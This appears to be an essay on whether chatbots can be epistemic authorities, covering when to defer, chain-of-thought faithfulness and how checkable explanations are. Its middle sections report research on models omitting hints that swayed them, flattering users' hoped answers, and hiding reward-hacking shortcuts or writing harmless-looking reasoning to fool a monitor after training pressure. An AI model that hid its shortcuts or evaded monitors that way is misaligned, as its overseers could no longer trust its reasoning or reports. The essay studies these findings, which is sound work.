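Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than the people who rely on it, and language models arguably do neither. Yet people relate to chatbots much as laypeople relate to experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes the three solutions Hauswald considers: denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs or similar mental states, or changing the standard view. Hauswald chooses the third. He proposes that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify belief, which they can be if they are reliable.

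Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. He would not change the definition, and would reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, unless they differ from people in a way that matters to the question. For example, one would choose between two chatbots as one chooses between rival experts, by considering factors such as their track records and possible biases.

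Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They also argue that a person who makes such a system properly part of her own work can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they grant AI alone only "weak authority in certain contexts".

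In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a different critic, but their reply also applies here. They say that the comparison with experts was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

Hauswald's side has the stronger case on whether to follow an answer. It is sensible to defer to tree rings about a tree's age, and nobody would average the ring count with her own guess. Bell's example is a good reason not to call tree rings authorities, but not a reason to distrust them. Understanding still matters to reliance, but less directly. A housing lawyer would ask the tenant where she lives, because the lawyer understands why it makes a difference. If a chatbot lacks that understanding, it should do worse on questions that leave out relevant facts, so the tenant needs to know its record on those questions in particular.

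### When overriding the answer pays

Now suppose the tenant can check the chatbot's answers with a method that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She uses it only when she and the chatbot disagree, and if it flags the chatbot's answer, she goes with her own. The table shows the results for 1,000 yes-or-no questions, assuming she is right 60% of the time and errors are independent.

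| | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the chatbot is wrong | 60 | 6 |
| Disagreements in which the chatbot is right | 360 | 396 |
| Errors that the check corrects | 48 | 4.8 |
| Right answers that the check throws away | 36 | 39.6 |
| Accuracy if she always follows the chatbot | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy with the check | 91.2% | about 95.5% |

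Checking slightly reduces her errors with the weaker chatbot, but with the better one it raises them from 10 in 1,000 to about 45. Her checking is as accurate as before, but the better chatbot makes so few mistakes that nearly all of the answers she flags are false alarms.

Whether overriding pays depends on how sharply the check separates wrong answers from right ones. If *a* is the chatbot's accuracy and *u* is the user's, overriding raises accuracy only if

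share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *u*) / *u*]

For the 90% chatbot, the right-hand side is 9 × 2/3 = 6. Her check in the table has a ratio of 80/10 = 8, so it is just worth using. For the 99% chatbot, the right-hand side is 66, so a check that caught 80% of its errors would have to flag fewer than about 1.2% of its right answers to be worth using. Her check stops being worth using once the chatbot is right more than about 92% of the time.

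This is also a better check than most people seem to have. Someone using it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a difference of 70 percentage points, about twice that of the best group in Shaw and Nave's experiments. When Berger and colleagues' participants disagreed with an AI system, they rejected its wrong answers as often as this check does, but they also rejected 66% of its right ones. At those rates, the tenant using the 90%-accurate chatbot would be right 71% of the time.

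So as models improve, casual checking can do harm. If the tenant rereads a reply, feels that something is off and goes back to her first guess, she will usually end up with a worse answer. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* makes a related argument about human experts, saying that the Enlightenment ideal of unrestricted critical thinking can mislead people.

But the harm comes from what she does after the flag. If she responds by reading the official guidance, and the guidance always settles the matter, she reaches 94.8% with the weaker chatbot and about 99.5% with the better one. These searches take time, however. With the better chatbot she would look up about 44 questions in 1,000, and about 40 of those searches would only confirm its answer.

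The assumption of independent errors also matters. If she tends to be wrong on the same questions as the chatbot, as people are when it repeats a tempting mistake, she has fewer chances to correct it, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the extreme case where she is wrong whenever the chatbot is wrong, she should go with its answer in every disagreement, so checking disagreements cannot help.

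### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Say the chatbot tells the tenant that she would win in court, and she doubts it. If the chatbot is right six times in seven, suing is worth the risk only if losing would cost her less than six times what she stands to win.

Another omission is that millions of people may share the same error. If 1,000 tenants ask 1,000 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, about 100 tenants get a wrong answer, and those 100 are likely to meet someone who was told otherwise. If all 1,000 ask one chatbot that gives the wrong deadline, they may all send the same mistaken letter, and comparing answers will only reassure them. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* similarly warns that using AI centrally to fight misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, and it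 recommends using AI to support open argument among human intermediaries instead. Each tenant may be right to defer, but everyone is better off if some of them look up the deadline and report what they find.

The track-record argument doesn't apply to questions of value. A chatbot might estimate the tenant's chance of winning, and its estimates could have a track record. But there is no agreed answer to whether she should take an elderly landlord to court over a small sum, so there is no way to establish that a chatbot is right about such questions 90% of the time. She can still ask for its view, as people ask friends, but the track-record argument is not a reason to let that view replace her own.

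Finally, someone has to be responsible for the decision. Mizrahi argues that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable for their outputs. Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This seems too strong for beliefs, since tree rings can justify a belief about a tree's age without anyone taking responsibility for them. But responsibility matters a lot when someone acts on an answer. If a lawyer gives the tenant bad advice, she has someone to complain to and perhaps to claim against, but if the advice comes from a chatbot, she will probably bear the loss herself.

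The tenant also can't easily pass the blame on. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI built into their own minds or bodies remain just as responsible for mistakes in the result, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers. Someone who only typed a question into a chatbot is presumably no less responsible than those researchers. If the tenant signs a statement to a court, she is responsible for the claims in it.

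### Judging reliance by its result or by its reasons

Following an AI system's advice may be a good decision even if the advice turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two standards for appropriate reliance that researchers often confuse. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepts the answer when the AI could be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

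Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard. In one of their examples, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and gets advice from an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. She should obviously take the advice, but if this is the one case in 100,000 that the system gets wrong, her decision is a mistake by the outcome-graded standard. In another example, an AI system recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, a bank that followed both recommendations relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once, though it could not tell the applications apart.

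Discrimination scores are outcome-graded, and so is counting every accepted wrong answer as overreliance. It is therefore hard to conclude from the experiments on wrong answers that participants were foolish. By the strategy-graded standard, some of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants may have relied on the chatbot appropriately, given their past experience of chatbots. But Shaw and Nave's participants had puzzles that were easy to check, so accepting the chatbot's answer unchecked was a poor strategy even when the answer was right.

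How the strategy-graded standard applies depends on the basis for the user's expectation. The simplest basis is past performance, but a person who always follows the party with the better record can never do better than that party does alone. To do better, she has to use information about the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A user can also consider the kind of answer. If a system's "yes" answers are rarely wrong but its "no" answers often are, she can accept a "yes" and check a "no".

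Fok and Weld acknowledge that people may estimate these chances badly, and that a team's performance may then fall. It makes more sense to judge reliance by what the user had reason to expect, given what she knew and could easily have found out, than by what she actually expected. If her actual expectation were the standard, someone who believed everything a chatbot told her would always be relying appropriately. The tenant, then, shouldn't rely on the thirty-day deadline yet, even if it turns out to be correct, because she could have told the chatbot where she lives.

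## Whether an explanation shows how the answer was produced

The chatbot gave the tenant three reasons why her landlord can't keep the deposit, and many people would say that these make its answer transparent. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The explanation reports what produced the answer.
2. Or, failing that, it gives grounds that a reader can check.
3. The reader examines the explanation.
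4. She therefore accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

"Transparent" can mean that the tenant sees how the chatbot arrived at its answer, or that she sees whether the answer is right. The first meaning requires premise 1, and also premise 3 if she is to see anything. The second requires premises 2 and 3 and should lead to the result in 4. An accurate report of how the chatbot arrived at its answer could also help her judge whether it is right, but less directly, because she would have to know whether the method was good. For example, if the chatbot reported that it had guessed where she lives, she would know not to rely on the deadline.

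Researchers often assume premise 1. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on this text accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (14 of 35, or 40%).

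### Where the explanation comes from

A language model generates text in small pieces, computing each one from the text so far, and it generates reasons the same way as answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model asked for its reasons has no access to information about how it computed its answer. The model's reply to the tenant began with "no", and the model then wrote reasons that fit a "no". Those reasons may be the considerations that led to the answer, but the process doesn't guarantee that they are.

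A model's explanation can differ widely from how it produced the answer, even in simple arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a kind of lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other features that calculate the sum. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

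Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. Hashim (2026) compares this text to a scratchpad in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* A model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Displayed reasoning is better evidence of how the answer was produced than reasons written afterwards, because it comes before the answer and can affect it.

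But the model also does a lot of computation that it never writes down, much of it in parallel. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the square root of 144. A model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones at the same time. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning doesn't change the answer, because the other routes still lead to 12.

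Written steps can also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. A model may calculate that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then later use the correct figure of 13 without mentioning the change. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Users often don't see even this text in full. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a product may hide it, have a smaller model summarise it, or show only a label such as "analysing" or "evaluating". A summary can omit parts of the reasoning, and it also lacks whatever the reasoning left out. If the tenant sees only the word "evaluating" for a few seconds, she learns almost nothing about what the chatbot did with her question.

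### What a faithful explanation would need

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really depends on the stated steps, and they are not a cover for something else.
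- Completeness: the explanation includes every important cause, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the reasoning is correct by ordinary standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about the last condition, soundness. They first say that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out. If a model fails to carry the one in a sum and its explanation shows this, the explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

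### Testing explanations with hints

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it.

Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2023 in which researchers arranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations contained no mention of the pattern, only reasons for whichever option they had picked.

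Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study used six types of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an explanation's length doesn't show that it includes what influenced the answer.

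Other researchers traced what happened inside a model when they gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model wrote out what looked like an ordinary derivation of 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Those models are now old. Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. So some models now mention most of the hints that influence them, but users would struggle to tell whether theirs does.

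Hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people did worse than most, at 53.9%. This type matters most for the tenant, because her message makes clear which answer she is hoping for.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in Anthropic's study, scored 59% in another study, which Barez and colleagues describe. In a third, which Young describes, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is also difficult. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

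Young also searched for words related to the hints and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. That seems too strong, since a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. But most users read only the final answer, so most would not learn about the hint either way.

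### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a large model. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe steps that helped produce the answer.

The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then put the explanations that failed through two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its answer changed. With one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could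 check with the second test contained a step that affected the answer.

Each model also answered the same question many times, to test whether it would mention the hint at least once. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model did so close to 90% of the time within 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the rate when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

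The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the tenant gets only one explanation. A model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation, whatever the question, would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89).

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. But the missing part may be what a user most needs. If the chatbot answered "no" mainly because she sounded aggrieved, three relevant sentences about deposit law would leave out her best reason to be suspicious. Premise 1 fails here whether one calls the omission unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

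### Causes that nobody planted

A planted hint is also artificial, and real conversations may contain stranger influences on a model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for them. The system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users, and has an AI model pick out surprising behaviour. It then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

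In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed a short function in a computer program. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names apparently caused the error, although they don't affect what the function does.

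Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. By this standard, an explanation that attributed the error to the inputs' names would be good, because someone could use it to predict that renaming the inputs prevents the error. When the researchers ran the system on models that display their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning, including some cases where the reasoning was unfaithful.

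The researchers also gave an AI predictor three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable form, but it predicted the effects of edits no better than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour. So at present, even a specialist with access to the model may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

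The tenant could try a crude version of this experiment by asking the question again from the landlord's side. If the answer changed to "yes", the way she told the story might have shaped the first reply, whatever reasons the chatbot gave. But she would have to ask several times each way, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question.

### Training can make the gap wider

Training models to write better reasoning can make that reasoning look better without making it more faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The model failed to mention 11.2% of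 the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

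The run was small, and Google did not use it in any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from OpenAI researchers, who rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

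Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. It also suggests that companies that display reasoning to customers may make it less informative if they train models to make it pleasant or reassuring.

### Should users see the reasoning at all?

Lack and colleagues think an explanation doesn't show how the answer was produced. They argue that displayed reasoning resembles a person thinking aloud, with phrases about reconsidering the evidence or revising an assumption. This encourages users to see the chatbot as able to reason and judge, and so as something they could hand a judgement over to. They don't claim that this alone makes people defer, since everyone knows people who can think but whose advice they wouldn't take. Users also have to believe that the system knows better than they do. Machines already have a reputation for precision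 and objectivity, and appearing to reason like a person adds to it.

On this view, the tenant might defer to the chatbot because it seems to have thought about her case, even though its explanation is poor evidence that it did. Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their outputs "should be actively discouraged". They also recommend that courses on using AI warn against it.

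They would base reliance on evidence about results instead, and borrow a comparison with medicine from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors often don't know exactly how a drug works, but they prescribe it because good trials show it helps certain patients. Similar trials could show when an AI tool is worth using, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. This resembles the track-record argument for deferring to an authority, and it has the same difficulty for the tenant, because she has no trial of chatbots on deposit law in her area to rely on.

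Their argument works well against premise 1, but their recommendation goes further than the argument supports. Reasons can be useful even if they don't report how the chatbot reached its answer. If the tenant had received only a "no", she would not have known that a deadline might settle the matter, or what to look up. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the more moderate proposal that people treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of how it reached its conclusion. Whether readers can check such arguments is a separate question from whether they do. Lack and colleagues' paper is mainly conceptual, so it can't show how often displayed reasoning leads people to defer.

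### What developers can still learn from it

Reasoning text can be useful to developers even when it is unreliable. They have people or other AI models monitor it for signs of misconduct, and these monitors don't need every explanation to be complete. At the end of the Google run, after the penalty had made the text less reliable, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Someone reading thousands of these texts would find many shortcuts and could then investigate how the model was taking them.

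If a model's reasoning text reveals a problem two times in three, a developer who sees many answers will soon learn that the problem exists, but the tenant has only one answer and can't tell whether its reasoning text leaves the problem out. Lack and colleagues accept that developers use reasoning text to find problems, so their proposal to keep it from users doesn't conflict with monitoring.

Reasoning text is also more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that on hard problems, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach an answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly argues that a task's difficulty influences whether the written reasoning affects the answer. A capable model can probably answer a simple question about a deposit without written reasoning,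 so any reasoning it displays may have little effect on the answer. Displayed reasoning may therefore reveal least about how the answer was produced for the everyday questions that people most often ask chatbots.

Even developers may find this text less useful in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Various improvements in how companies build and train models increase one or other of these abilities. OpenAI says both measures are imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

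A change in design could have a similar effect. In September 2026, some safety researchers became worried after reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its computation before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning text interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

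### Faithful but wrong, unfaithful but right

Suppose the chatbot's reasons really did produce its answer to the tenant. It recalled a thirty-day deadline, compared it with the six weeks since she moved out, and concluded that her landlord was too late. It also told her which region's law it was using, and she lives in that region. This explanation is faithful, but the deadline in it could still be mistaken. If the limit there is sixty days, the landlord still has time to send a bill and the answer may be wrong.

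Suppose the chatbot answered "no" because she was clearly hoping for a "no", and then produced three reasons to support it. This explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the main cause of the answer. But all three reasons might be correct statements of the law in her area. She would then have a right answer and good reasons for it, although those reasons played little part in producing it.

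Faithfulness also seems to be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. The final answer did tend to be less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This might help researchers detect doubtful answers, but the tenant can't measure faithfulness or the model's certainty.

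Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This fits badly with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, because an argument can be good whatever led someone to make it. If the tenant confirms all three reasons from official sources, she can safely use them in a letter to her landlord. She would treat a lawyer's advice in much the same way. Even if the lawyer recognised the type of case at once and worked out the reasons later, the tenant could use those reasons in her letter if they were correct.

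Barez and colleagues answer that comparing AI with people is too generous to AI, because others can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a model's account without checking it. Training can also teach a model to hide what drives its answers, as happened in the OpenAI experiment. These are good reasons to want faithful explanations from AI systems, but they don't make faithfulness a test of whether a particular answer is right.

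Faithfulness matters more when the tenant decides whether to use the chatbot again. If the chatbot based its answer on the law, she has some reason to expect it to do so next time, but if it was responding to her tone, it will probably agree with her again, even when the law is on her landlord's side.

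## Whether an explanation lets the reader check the answer

Premise 2 of the argument for transparency was that an explanation gives readers reasons they can check, whether or not it reports what produced the answer. Some explanations do this, but many of the reasons in a chatbot's reply are just more claims the reader would have to check.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. For a single decision, they consider the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant. An unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person check the answer. A full list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model is faithful but may not help at all.

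### Solving a maze and checking a route

Their main example is a maze. An AI system has to determine whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She doesn't need to know how the system found the route or how often its answers are right.

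In computer science, a certificate is something that makes an answer quick to check. Suppose someone asks whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, and the number triples with each extra point. But a finished colouring serves as a certificate, because anyone can check it by looking at each linked pair of points, or 40 pairs if the network has 40 links.

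Even a system too unreliable to defer to under the track-record argument is useful if its explanations let people check its answers well enough. Fok and Weld imagine a system that names the object in a picture correctly only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the system's right answers and work out the rest herself, so she would be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

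A certificate can often prove a "yes" answer but not a "no". Suppose the question is whether a maze's exit can be reached. If the system draws a route that crosses a wall, the reader can see that this route fails, but another might still reach the exit. If the system answers "no", it has no route to draw.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest one. A route to one exit doesn't show whether another is closer. They expect people would do better if the system drew the shortest route to each exit. That would probably help, but people would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist. Someone who asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight has the same difficulty, because a link to a fare can confirm that it exists but not that it is the lowest.

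### The evidence from earlier studies

To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they recorded whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanations enabled verification | People and AI together beat both alone | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but perhaps not because of the explanations | 3 |
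| Yes | Yes | 5 |

In the three unclear cases, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

Most of the failures involved explanations that show which parts of the input influenced the AI most. For example, a system might wrongly classify a film review as positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss the error. Highlighting can work when one passage is enough to confirm the answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia article, they can check the answer by reading that sentence.

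The pattern in the table has no exceptions, which is a reason to ask how Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification. They give no procedure, and they presumably knew each experiment's result. In two of the experiments, people answered questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld classified the one that failed as not enabling verification and the one that succeeded as enabling it. People in the successful experiment could interact with the AI, which may be a real difference, but such differences are also easy to find after seeing the results.

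The table also fits a simpler theory, that explanations showing which inputs mattered are just unhelpful. Of the 21 failures, 17 used this type of explanation, and none of the five successes did. The seven results with written reasons, which is what chatbots give, are the most informative. Four were successes, two were failures and one was unclear, so the case that checkable explanations help depends heavily on how Fok and Weld classified these seven. A better test would have people who don't know the results rate how easy each explanation is to check, and then see whether their ratings predict who benefits.

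The theory is still plausible, since it is hard to see how an explanation that doesn't expose a system's errors could help people catch them. But the table is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure checkability directly. They call it error verifiability. A rater sees a question and a model's answer and judges whether the answer is right, either with the model's explanation or without it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups and calculate the share of each group that raters judge correctly once they have the explanation:

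- *v*<sub>FP</sub>: wrong answers that raters accepted without the explanation
- *v*<sub>TN</sub>: wrong answers that raters rejected without it
- *v*<sub>FN</sub>: right answers that raters rejected without it
- *v*<sub>TP</sub>: right answers that raters accepted without it

The overall score is the average of the four:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

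A rater who accepts every answer gets 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the four groups, for a score of 0.5, however accurate the model is. A perfect rater scores 1. If the groups count equally, discrimination is 2*v*<sub>bal</sub> − 1, so a score of 0.8 means that raters accept right answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

The researchers took 200 questions from each of five standard tests, two in mathematics and three in factual knowledge. Three small AI models did nearly all of the rating, because human raters would have been too expensive. To check whether the AI models were a reasonable substitute, they had 19 students rate answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the students and the AI raters was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this high, but it seems moderate.

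The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The sample is too small to show that explanations lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped. These students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the answer themselves, so they had less to gain from an explanation than someone like the tenant.

#### Better models, less checkable errors?

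More accurate models often scored worse. On primary-school arithmetic problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and scored 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. Raters rejected some of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but after reading one, they still rejected only 26% of those answers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they improve, without their errors becoming easier to detect. They may be right, but the scores could have other causes. A model that is right 96% of the time makes few mistakes, probably on the hardest or most confusing questions, and those mistakes would be difficult to spot in anyone's work. The AI raters were also allowed to reason before judging a bare answer, but not before judging one with an explanation. The researchers chose this arrangement because it matched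 the students best, but the raters may have missed some errors because they reasoned less.

The trend has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models, 0.83. The paper also says that the training which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant leaves verifiability roughly unchanged, but in all eight of its comparisons the score rose, by between 0.05 and 0.13. The evidence is fairly good that accuracy and verifiability don't always go together, but weaker that improving a model makes its explanations worse.

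#### Rewriting the explanation

The researchers then had a model rewrite explanations without changing the answers. Making the text more formal, simpler or more clearly divided into steps had mixed effects, and on the arithmetic problems it lowered the score for all three models tested. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain hardly helped either, because the models' confidence often didn't match whether their answers were correct.

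Two methods worked better. In the first, called reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the explanation with several other attempts at the same question, then rewrites it to point out steps that may be wrong. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both mathematics tests, but it didn't work reliably on factual questions.

For those, the researchers used oracle-rephrase, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim. The rewritten explanation then includes a note beside any claim that is false or impossible to verify. Scores on the two factual tests rose by 0.03 to 0.09. These modest gains come from new information rather than better wording. A reader who believes the notes without checking them is also delegating to the second model. If that model had the same wrong deadline for the tenant's area as the chatbot, it would leave the error unmarked.

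### What makes support easy to check

Chatbots can support an answer in several ways, and some are much easier to check than others. The table starts with the least checkable.

| What the chatbot gives | How a reader can check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible reason | Compare it with what she already knows | Anything she doesn't know |
| A worked calculation | Redo the arithmetic | The figures or the method |
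| A quotation with its source | Find the words in the source | The source may be mistaken, outdated or about another place |
| Code she can run | Run it on cases where she knows the result | Cases she didn't try |
| A machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read what was proved | The statement may differ from the one she cares about |

The order is rough because it depends on the question. A calculation is enough to check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but in most practical questions the arithmetic is easy and the figures are more likely to be wrong. A quotation ranks higher because it leads the reader to evidence that the chatbot didn't write, although few people open the sources they are given.

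Code ranks higher still because someone can test it without understanding it. In the case Karvonen and colleagues found, a model's output gave the range of numbers a short function produced as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. A person who couldn't read the function could run it 20 times. If all ten values were equally likely, she would have a 99% chance of seeing a 10 or an 11, which would show that the model was wrong. If she saw neither, she would have good evidence for its answer but no proof.

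### A proof that people can verify but not yet understand

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking.

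A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
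4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accept the proof.

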